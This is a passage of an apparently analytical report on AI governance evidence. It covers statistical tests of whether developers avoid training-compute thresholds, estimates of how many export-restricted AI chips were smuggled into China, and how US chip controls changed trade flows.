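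Individual judgements can also move a model across the threshold. Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead listed the model at 10^25 FLOP, reasoning that it had probably used at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. That assumption is sensible, but a few such decisions could create or erase an excess of three models.

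Selective disclosure could look like bunching. A developer just below the threshold has a reason to publish its compute figure, because the figure shows that the extra duties do not apply, while a developer just above may prefer not to. If there are six models on each side, and developers disclose compute for all six below but only two above, the public data will show fewer models above the threshold even though no developer changed how it trained its models.

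Developers could also change their reported figures without changing their actual compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the UK and the former US executive order have all relied on self-reported figures. Estimates from the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, so a developer might honestly calculate 8 × 10^24 with one and 1.4 × 10^25 with the other. If developers tend to report the lower figure, bunching in the reported figures would reflect a choice of method.

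### What the public databases show

No published study appears to have tested for bunching at either threshold. Epoch AI's list of large models gives some idea of how much data such a study would have. In mid-2025, it contained 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1–2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 |
| 2–4 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 |
| More than 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 |
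| No figure, but probably above 10^25 | 8 |

Only two of the 33 models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI described the Claude Opus 4 estimate as speculative. It also named 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 but could not be sure about, so as many as 55 models could have been above that threshold.

The two lowest bands in the table each cover a doubling of compute, and they contain nearly equal numbers of models, so developers don't seem to have avoided the range just above 10^25. This is weak evidence about the EU's rule because nearly all of these models came out before the duties began in August 2025, and many of the compute estimates are so uncertain that the models could belong in a different band.

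Epoch AI gave nine of the 33 models (27%) high-precision estimates and describes only one figure, for Inflection-2, as reported directly by the developer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameters, dataset sizes or training times of their most compute-intensive models. A bunching test on public data would therefore depend largely on guesses about how much compute was used by the companies the thresholds were written for.

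Smaller models are missing for other reasons. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a record. Excluding later versions built on them, there were 70 such models in 2023, and 44 (63%) had a compute figure, including estimates. The further a threshold falls behind the largest models, the less likely a model near it is to be notable, so bunching below 10^25 could become harder to detect each year.

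The number of models above the thresholds should grow quickly. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. More models would make a bunching test more powerful if their developers disclosed how much compute they used.

The leading developers are unlikely to stay below the threshold for long to avoid these rules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. The largest companies spend far more on a model, and with training compute growing fivefold a year, a company that stayed at the threshold would soon fall behind. Bunching just below the threshold is more plausible among smaller developers, for whom 10^25 FLOP is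 a large run and a compliance team is a significant expense.

The EU's AI Office could run a much better test than outsiders can. Erben and colleagues explain that every developer of a general-purpose model must document its training compute and give the figure to the office on request, even for models below the threshold. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that the office can now enforce these duties. The office could request figures for every model between, say, 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP and count them.

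Erben and colleagues recommend asking developers for both a hardware-based and a parameter-based compute figure, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This would catch only gross misreporting. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 would be off by a factor of about 3.3 and would pass. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which might catch this developer but would also flag developers who were simply efficient.

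### Comparing models on either side of the threshold

Bunching tests look for developers avoiding a threshold. To measure a threshold's effect on the developers it covers, researchers often use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. Suppose developers publish an average of 12 safety tests for models trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP and seven for models trained with slightly less. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly different from one trained with 9 × 10^24, so the rule is the likely reason for the extra five tests. In practice, researchers fit a line to the cases on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

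A regression discontinuity assumes that nothing except the rule changes at the threshold, including the kind of developer on each side. Suppose a company with no safety staff trims its model to 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the duties, while a company with a large safety team trains at 1.1 × 10^25 without worrying about them. The second company would have published more tests anyway, so the comparison would overstate the rule's effect. Economists therefore check first for bunching, an unusually large number of cases just on one side of the threshold. Here that check is so weak that finding no bunching would be little evidence that developers aren't choosing their side.

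There are also too few companies. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Two models from one company usually follow the same publication policy, so ten models from three companies provide little more information than one model from each. A company with one model above the threshold may also apply the same procedures to its smaller models, which would make the rule's effect look smaller than it is.

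The EU's law makes the comparison even less clear, because developers can contest their classification and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the stricter category. Some models are therefore not in the category their compute implies, and errors in estimating compute would place others on the wrong side of the threshold. Both problems make the measured jump smaller.

### Revenue and user numbers

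The $500 million revenue test that triggers SB 53's fuller duties is in one respect better suited to regression discontinuity than a compute threshold, because developers have less reason to stay below it deliberately. Hyperdimensional argues that companies want to grow but want to spend less on compute. A developer would be unlikely to turn away $50 million of business to avoid duties that carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Accountants can also measure revenue more precisely than outsiders can estimate compute, although private companies need not publish their revenue.

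The small number of companies is again the obstacle. The comparison would need several developers that have trained models above 10^26 FLOP and have revenues close to $500 million, but there may be only one or two at any time.

The million-user test in California's AI Transparency Act was more promising. Many companies run image or audio generators, and one with 900,000 monthly users can't easily control whether it will have a million next month. Researchers could compare how often companies on either side of the threshold offered a detection tool, but the state removed the test about eight weeks after the duties began, so they would have to rely on archived pages from that period. Traffic estimates are also uncertain, so researchers could place some companies on the wrong side of the threshold, as they could with compute estimates.

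Removing the test made a difference-in-differences study possible, because smaller companies took on duties that larger ones already had. Researchers could compare the change in labelling at companies that had 500,000 users with the change at those that had two million. They should leave out the detection-tool requirement, because the state relaxed it at the same time.

A threshold that is easy to evaluate may still be a poor way to choose whom to regulate. The number of users is a reasonable guide to how far unlabelled images will spread. But a developer with few customers and little revenue could build a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack, and no one knows before a model's release how many users it will have.

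### Compute as a first filter

The case for regulating by compute depends on how well compute predicts risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly steadily as training compute increases. Lower error generally means greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if people misuse it or if it fails where many people rely on it. Compute is also a practical measure. Developers can calculate it before training starts, cloud providers can check it without seeing the model, and a threshold spares small companies because compute is expensive.

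Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use a threshold only as an initial filter. A model above it would prompt notification and closer examination, which would determine the safeguards the developer needs. They acknowledge that capability tests track risk more closely, but regulators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Neither the EU nor the US government justified the threshold it chose. Better data and training methods can replace compute, and small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also cites Goodhart's law,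 which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When a law doesn't specify exactly which operations count toward the threshold, developers can exploit the gaps.

The comparison between Aya and BLOOM is weaker evidence against compute than it looks, because it compares parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. The broader point about efficiency still holds. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its developers selected their data more carefully. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

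Erben and colleagues answer several of Hooker's objections. The threshold does not need to catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can designate a small one individually. They would raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year so that it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This is a good answer if the aim is to learn what the newest models can do, but it is less persuasive if lawmakers want to regulate every model with a particular dangerous ability. As efficiency improved, the threshold would have to fall, and it would then also catch many older, harmless models.

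Hooker prefers a threshold that moves automatically with each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A moving threshold would be harder to avoid because training usually takes two to six months, so a developer might not know where the threshold would be when its model was finished. Erben and colleagues warn that companies might instead time their disclosures to influence the next threshold.

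### Compute spent after pretraining

Both 2024 papers appeared before developers began to rely heavily on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Until then, most gains had come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14%.

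The original argument for leaving out training after pretraining no longer holds. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model after pretraining. A model with the same proportions and 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining would have used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total (9 × 10^24 ÷ 0.8). That total is above the EU's threshold, but a regulator who counted only pretraining would put the model below it. The EU and California both count later training, so this change hasn't made their definitions outdated.

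Neither threshold counts inference, the compute a model uses each time it answers a question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that if developers gained more from inference than from pretraining, compute thresholds would no longer track the source of new capabilities and more companies could produce advanced models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, similarly argued that the EU's threshold could soon become a poor proxy for risk. However, Stanford HAI finds that the training compute of leading models has continued to rise, so developers seem to be using more inference as well as larger training runs.

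*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that would take 10^26 in a model that answers immediately. Erben and colleagues consider this extra computing outside the thresholds' purpose because it usually happens after the developer releases the model. But a customer who can pay for it may get capabilities beyond those expected from the model's training compute.

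A bunching test would not detect this shift, because a developer that replaced training with inference on that scale would have a model with a hundredth of the training compute, far from the cluster researchers were looking for. To find out whether a threshold still covers the most capable models, researchers could count how many of each year's 20 best performers exceed it. If the number fell from 18 to 12 in two years, coverage would have dropped from 90% to 60%. Clustering just beneath the threshold would suggest avoidance, while a wide scatter below it would suggest technical change. Researchers would have to exclude compute figures that Epoch AI inferred from test scores, because those estimates are based on the relationship between compute and capability that is being tested.

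## Estimating how many restricted chips reach China

Probably nobody knows how many restricted chips smugglers have taken into China, because each smuggler sees only part of the trade and has reason to hide it. Researchers therefore estimate the total from indirect evidence. Some count the known cases and scale up to account for undetected ones. Others estimate sales by dealers inside China, or look for shipments that one country's customs service recorded and another's did not.

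### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power smugglers had physically moved into China by the end of 2025. It starts from a database of 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. The cases involve about 157,000 chips in total, or about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second number is larger because many of the chips were Nvidia B200s, each about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100.

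Two cases make up 89% of the total. In the larger one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as allegedly diverted.

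Neither case proves how many chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers did, although other passages suggest that most of the servers in the case did. Megaspeed's missing chips could be in a warehouse or in a data centre that Nvidia didn't check. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips, reached China. It then reduces the total for all 12 cases by about a fifth because some allegations may be false or exaggerated.

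The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that has come to light:

estimated total = (alleged amount × share that holds up) ÷ detection rate.

A rough estimate uses the middle of each range. Adding about 106,000 H100-equivalents from Supermicro, 55,000 from Megaspeed and 30,000 from the other ten cases gives 191,000. Reducing this by a fifth leaves 153,000. Dividing that by Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25% gives a total of about 610,000. Epoch AI itself used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The median result was about 530,000.

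The total changes a great deal if only the detection rate changes.

| Assumed detection rate | Estimated total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%), and its 90% range for this half of the estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million. The table varies only the detection rate and covers almost the same range, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from that rate, which nobody has measured.

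Epoch AI based the detection rate on estimates for other offences, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that smuggled chips are easier to detect than most contraband, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable, but estimates of tax evasion can draw on random audits, and Epoch AI had no random sample of Chinese data centres.

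A single detection rate may also be too simple, because billion-dollar schemes are probably easier to find than small ones. If investigators had found 80% of the compute in schemes as large as the top two but only 10% of the rest, the rough calculation would give about 400,000 instead of 610,000.

Changes in the number of known cases are just as hard to interpret. Suppose investigators find 50,000 smuggled chips one year and 100,000 the next. If their detection rate rose from 20% to 50%, smuggling fell from 250,000 chips to 200,000 even though the number found doubled.

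Later discoveries can at least rule out some detection rates. In November 2026, the news outlet The Information alleged that one network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, the shipments were worth at least $7.5 billion, and Reuters could not verify the allegations. If the allegations are true, all these chips arrived by the end of 2025, and none were in Epoch AI's database (where most of the Megaspeed chips are of a newer type), the known total would rise from 282,000 to roughly 520,000 H100-equivalents. The April database could then have captured at most 54% of the compute smuggled into China, which would rule out a detection rate of 80% and the lowest totals in the table.

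Physical evidence is stronger but much rarer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips was found in a Shanghai data centre, and that its manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a system it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The discovery establishes that these chips reached China, which an import record cannot do, but a find of 72 chips is almost no help in estimating the total.

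### Estimating sales inside China

Epoch AI made a separate estimate from the resale market. It multiplied the number of dealers by the average number of chips each sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so dealers advertise and some talk to reporters. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

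For example, 75 dealers each selling 1,500 chips a year would sell 112,500. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, so the total would be 112,500 ÷ 0.82, or about 137,000 chips a year. The average per dealer is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI's range runs from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and it allows for even larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US had banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Dealers may also exaggerate their sales to attract customers, and a chip that one dealer sells to another can be counted twice.

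The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined this estimate with the one from known cases, which it weighted more heavily. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined range is narrower than either of the ranges behind it because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both. An unusually high draw from one was usually paired with a more typical draw from the other, so extreme results became rarer. This method is sound if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but the estimates share some evidence. Five of the 12 cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale evidence, and the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may include some of those in the Supermicro indictment. If press reports tend to exaggerate, both estimates will be too high, and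 averaging won't correct the error. A more cautious range would run from the lower end of one estimate, 180,000, to the upper end of the other, 2.3 million.

### How far the estimates confirm one another

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated smuggling in 2024. Its median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, based on a model that extrapolated from cases reported in the press. As a check, the CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

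*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, then added an estimate for 2025. The table gives the medians as Epoch AI converted them.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |

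The three estimates are close for such an uncertain quantity, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they share data and sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and added it to its own figure of 312,000 to reach a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of dealers in 2024 and for most of their sales from CNAS. All three relied on press reports, and two orders worth $120 million and $103 million appear in both the CNAS report and Epoch AI's database. If CNAS misjudged the size of the average dealer, the error would carry over into both later totals.

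The estimates depend heavily on the same few events, as the Supermicro indictment shows. News of that one case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's database includes the same case, so the two estimates for 2025 were unlikely to differ much about it.

Some of the disagreement between estimates comes from counting chips in different units. ChinaTalk treated the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as 140,000 H100-equivalents. But about a third of them were older A100s, each equivalent to about 0.3 of an H100, so Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents.

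ChinaTalk also published a second, independent calculation of how much compute China would need to train and run its models. Both methods put the total available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including Chinese-made chips and computing rented abroad. Their agreement is better evidence about the total than about smuggling, because ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is wide, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Smuggling could be twice ChinaTalk's estimate, or close to zero, and the total would still be within that range.

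### Mirror trade statistics

Most goods that cross a border should appear twice in official statistics, as an export from one country and an import into the other. Economists call a comparison of the two records mirror statistics. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used it to study importers who avoided Chinese taxes. For 1,663 products in 1998, they compared the exports to China that Hong Kong recorded with the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded, and defined the evasion gap as

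gap = log(recorded exports) − log(recorded imports).

If Hong Kong recorded exports of $100 million and China recorded imports of $80 million, the gap would be log(100 ÷ 80), or about 0.22. Fisman and Wei found that the gap grew by about 0.03 for each percentage point of tax. If the tax on this product were ten points higher, China would record about $59 million of the same $100 million in exports.

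They could learn little from the size of the gap alone. On average it was negative, because China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded in direct exports to China. Chinese customs officers had probably listed some goods that only passed through Hong Kong as Hong Kong products. But officers had no reason to make this mistake more often for highly taxed goods, so it couldn't explain why the gap rose with the tax.

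In 1996, the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types of furniture than for the least taxed, which suggests that importers were declaring one type as another. When China set the same tax rate for all furniture in 1997, the difference fell to about 3%.

Epoch AI applied the idea to AI chips in September 2026. According to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

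The gap runs in the opposite direction to the one tax evasion produces, as one would expect if smuggling caused it. Tax evaders deceive the importing country, whereas chip smugglers have more reason to deceive the exporting one. Malaysia has required permits to export advanced American AI chips since 2025. In October 2026, its customs service seized 30 AI servers declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If a similar shipment reached China and the importer declared it accurately, China would record an import of servers, but Malaysia would not record an export of them.

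There are also innocent explanations. China is supposed to record imports by country of origin, even if they arrive through another country. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a Hong Kong trader who resells it to a Chinese company, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, though this would account for only a small part of a sixfold difference. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in a country's export statistics. Some of the servers could have contained chips that Chinese companies were allowed to buy, such as the H20 before April 2025.

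Chip trade statistics contain large discrepancies even where nobody suspects smuggling. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must have net imports of about 15% of the world's chips, but official figures show it receiving only 3% of world chip imports. Many of the missing chips probably arrive inside phones and computers, which customs officers record under different headings.

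Researchers could separate smuggling from these other causes by testing whether the gap varies with the incentive to smuggle, as Fisman and Wei did. They could compare servers with computer equipment that no export control covers, before and after the US tightened its rules in October 2023. Suppose the annual gap grew from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion for servers, but only from $0.2 billion to $0.3 billion for a similar volume of uncontrolled equipment. Ordinary recording problems should affect both, so the extra $1.3 billion would be better evidence of smuggling than the whole gap. Researchers could also check whether the missing servers appear in Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong. A match would explain the gap in the statistics, but if the servers contained restricted chips, sending them to China through Hong Kong would still break American rules.

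At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. If the importers declared black-market prices, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, the figure would be between 85,000 and 113,000. Many of these chips may already be included in the estimate of 660,000, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. Smuggling through Malaysia could also exceed these figures, because a shipment that both countries record as something other than servers leaves no gap in the server figures.

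### What shipping records add

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual shipments instead of estimating national totals. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it also found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million.

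The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained about 450 chips, or 0.1% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and it says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume. Even so, a thousandfold difference is too large for these records to be a measure of the scale of smuggling. They are more useful for identifying buyers and routes that officials could investigate.

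Some of the shipments may have been legitimate, since chips can cross several borders for testing before they reach a customer. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that Vietnam has facilities for this. It also reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025. If that trade is part of the $13.4 million, it accounts for almost two thirds of the total, and a trend based on the other shipments would mean little.

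### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without bringing any into China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models in data centres there and take the finished models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia was checking that report. None of the smuggling estimates would include this kind of use.

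Chinese companies may get more compute by renting it abroad than from smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad (90% range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its estimate for smuggling. It calls this the most uncertain part of its work. The calculation includes a multiplier for unidentified data centres, and this multiplier has the same weakness as an assumed detection rate.

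Smuggling breaks the export rules, but the rules did not cover most of this rental. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS, the export-control agency, had advised that selling computing time fell outside its rules because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS reads its 2023 rule as covering cases such as a Chinese company using more than half of a data centre's computing power. That reading is disputed, but even under it, a company that rented a fifth of a data centre seems to have been outside the rule.

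The same company can appear in both kinds of evidence. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and had agreements to supply computing power to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* reports that the documents behind those deals neither identify who used the computing power nor show that any hardware went to China. Counting all of Megaspeed's imports as smuggled would therefore be a mistake. The US blacklisted Megaspeed and the subsidiary in November 2026, though Alibaba denies that the subsidiary diverted chips.

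The remote-access rule of November 2026 closes much of this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers access through intermediaries and can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts serving Chinese customers. The rule does not cover rentals below about 760 H100-equivalents. Parts of it also may not be lawful. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill.

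The new rule could increase smuggling. According to National Law Review, companies had little reason to divert chips into China while they could apparently rent them legally elsewhere. If, for example, rental fell from 1 million H100-equivalents to 400,000 and smuggling rose from 450,000 to 650,000, the total available to Chinese companies would fall by 400,000. But an evaluator who looked only at smuggling would see a 44% increase and might conclude that the rule had backfired.

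Better data may become available. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, and Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). CNAS proposed software that would let owners prove their chips are not in China. If owners had to run these checks regularly, officials could count the chips that did not respond, though some of those may just be broken.

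### Leakage and a control that still binds

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of all the computing power in China at the end of 2025. This share doesn't show how well the controls worked, because that depends on how much China would have bought without them. Suppose Chinese companies bought 460,000 H100-equivalents legally and smuggled 660,000, but would have imported 3 million without controls. Smuggling would then supply 59% of the imported compute, even though the controls had cut imports by 63%. If the companies would have imported only 1.3 million without controls, smuggling's share would be the same, but the cut would be just 14%.

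An effective control can raise the smuggled share of China's chip imports. If the US stopped every legal sale and one chip was still smuggled in, that share would be 100%.

Resale prices are some evidence that the controls limit China's access to chips. In two cases where Epoch AI lists both the manufacturer's price and the resale price, buyers paid about 28% and 106% more than the manufacturer charged. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could order the same chips from Nvidia. The markup reduces how many chips they can afford, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips.

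There is also evidence against a severe shortage, at least in 2024. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Weak demand could also have lowered rents, as could the large stock of chips that Chinese companies had bought legally before the rules tightened.

Estimates of how far smuggling offset the 2025 H20 ban depend on the unit of measurement. Chinese companies had legally imported almost $18 billion of H20s since 2024, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Spread over roughly five quarters, that is $3.6 billion and 44,000 H100-equivalents per quarter. During about three months of the ban, smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of chips, which Epoch AI also converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling therefore replaced little more than a quarter of the lost trade in dollars, but all of it in computing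 power.

Even the second comparison makes the ban look weaker than it was. Some of the smuggling would have happened anyway, and H100-equivalents understate the value of the H20, which has a lot of memory bandwidth and is better at running models than its raw speed suggests. The comparison is harder to interpret from July 2025, when the US lifted the ban and China then restricted H20 imports, because any later fall in legal sales may be due more to China's restrictions than to US policy.

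## Measuring how chip controls changed trade and company finances

Customs offices record the legal trade in chips and chipmaking machines, though not smuggled shipments, and many companies report their revenue and staff numbers. Researchers can use these records to estimate the effects of US controls with difference-in-differences.

When a chip control blocks a sale to a Chinese buyer, the American supplier loses revenue whether or not the control achieves its purpose. The control has its intended effect if the buyer has to do without the technology, but it has little effect on the buyer if a Dutch or Japanese company sells it a good substitute.

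### Comparing controlled and uncontrolled products

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, analysed monthly exports from the United States and six "third countries" from January 2017 to August 2024: the EU (which they count as one), Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. They did the analysis for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They chose 32 customs codes: 13 for chips and other finished components, 17 for chipmaking equipment and two for wafers, the discs on which manufacturers build chips.

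Bonnet and colleagues studied four waves of US controls. The first, in June 2020, restricted sales for military use, and the second, in August 2022, covered Nvidia's best AI chips. The third, a broad rule in October 2022, and the fourth, a tighter version that took effect in November 2023, each affected 11 chip codes and five equipment codes. They left out restrictions on named companies such as Huawei.

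For each exporter, they compared sales of controlled products to China with sales of the same products to other countries, and with sales of uncontrolled chip-industry products to China. This is a triple difference, like the test of SB 53 that also scores items the law doesn't require, except that with growth rates researchers divide instead of subtracting. Suppose exports of a controlled machine grow by 60% to China and 10% elsewhere, while exports of uncontrolled products grow by 20% to China and 5% elsewhere (the numbers are invented). The estimate is then

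(1.60 ÷ 1.10) ÷ (1.20 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 1.27,

or a rise of 27% due to the control. The table gives the real estimates for exports to China.

| Exporter | Chipmaking equipment | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | −22% |
| All six third countries | +66% | No clear change |
| EU | +139% | No clear change |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| South Korea | No clear change | No clear change |
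| Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

The fall in US chip exports (21.6% before rounding) is the intended effect, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 39% fall to almost no change. A second method, which ignores months with no trade, gives a fall of 36%. American chip exports to China had also been declining since the second half of 2021, before the three later waves.

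Taiwan's export figures may show more of the intended effect than America's. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips that Nvidia designs, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China would count as a Taiwanese export. US rules can also apply to foreign products made with American technology.

The 66% rise in third-country equipment exports is worth about $11.5 billion a year. US equipment exports to China did not clearly fall (the estimate is a 19% rise, with a range from −5% to +49%), so the third-country rise isn't simply business that American companies lost. Chinese factories seem to have bought more equipment overall, and the extra orders went mainly to Europe, Japan and Singapore. Without the controls, US exports might also have grown by 66%, in which case growth of 19% would leave them 28% below the level they would have reached.

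An earlier study, Hayakawa's *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (2024), reached different results for several countries. It found that US exports of chipmaking equipment to China did fall after October 2022. Dutch exports also fell, while Japan's did not change significantly. Hayakawa counted only one equipment code as controlled and had data only to September 2023, a few months after Dutch exports to China had begun to rise sharply. These choices probably explain much of the conflict, which is a reason not to rely on any single estimate.

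### Staggered start dates

The US controlled some products earlier than others, which can bias a simple estimate of the controls' effect. A standard regression compares newly controlled products with products whose status did not change at that time. The second group can include products controlled a year earlier, which may still be responding to their own controls.

Suppose a control raises third-country exports by 10 points in its first year and by another 20 in its second. Product A comes under the control in 2022 and product B in 2023. In 2023, B's exports rise by 10 points and A's by 20, so comparing B with A gives 10 − 20 = −10 points. The control would appear to have reduced B's exports even though it raised exports of both products.

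Economists call this a "forbidden comparison". To avoid it, Bonnet and colleagues also compared each newly controlled product only with products that the US had not yet controlled or never controlled. This second comparison gives an average rise in third-country equipment exports of about 22%, with a range from 3% to 46%.

The 22% figure is a third of the main estimate, but the two cover different periods. The 22% is an average over 11 months, starting with the month in which a control began. The average effect was roughly zero over the first eight months, but in the last three, exports were between 95% and 156% higher than the comparison predicted. The main estimate also includes later months, so it would be higher if the increase lasted.

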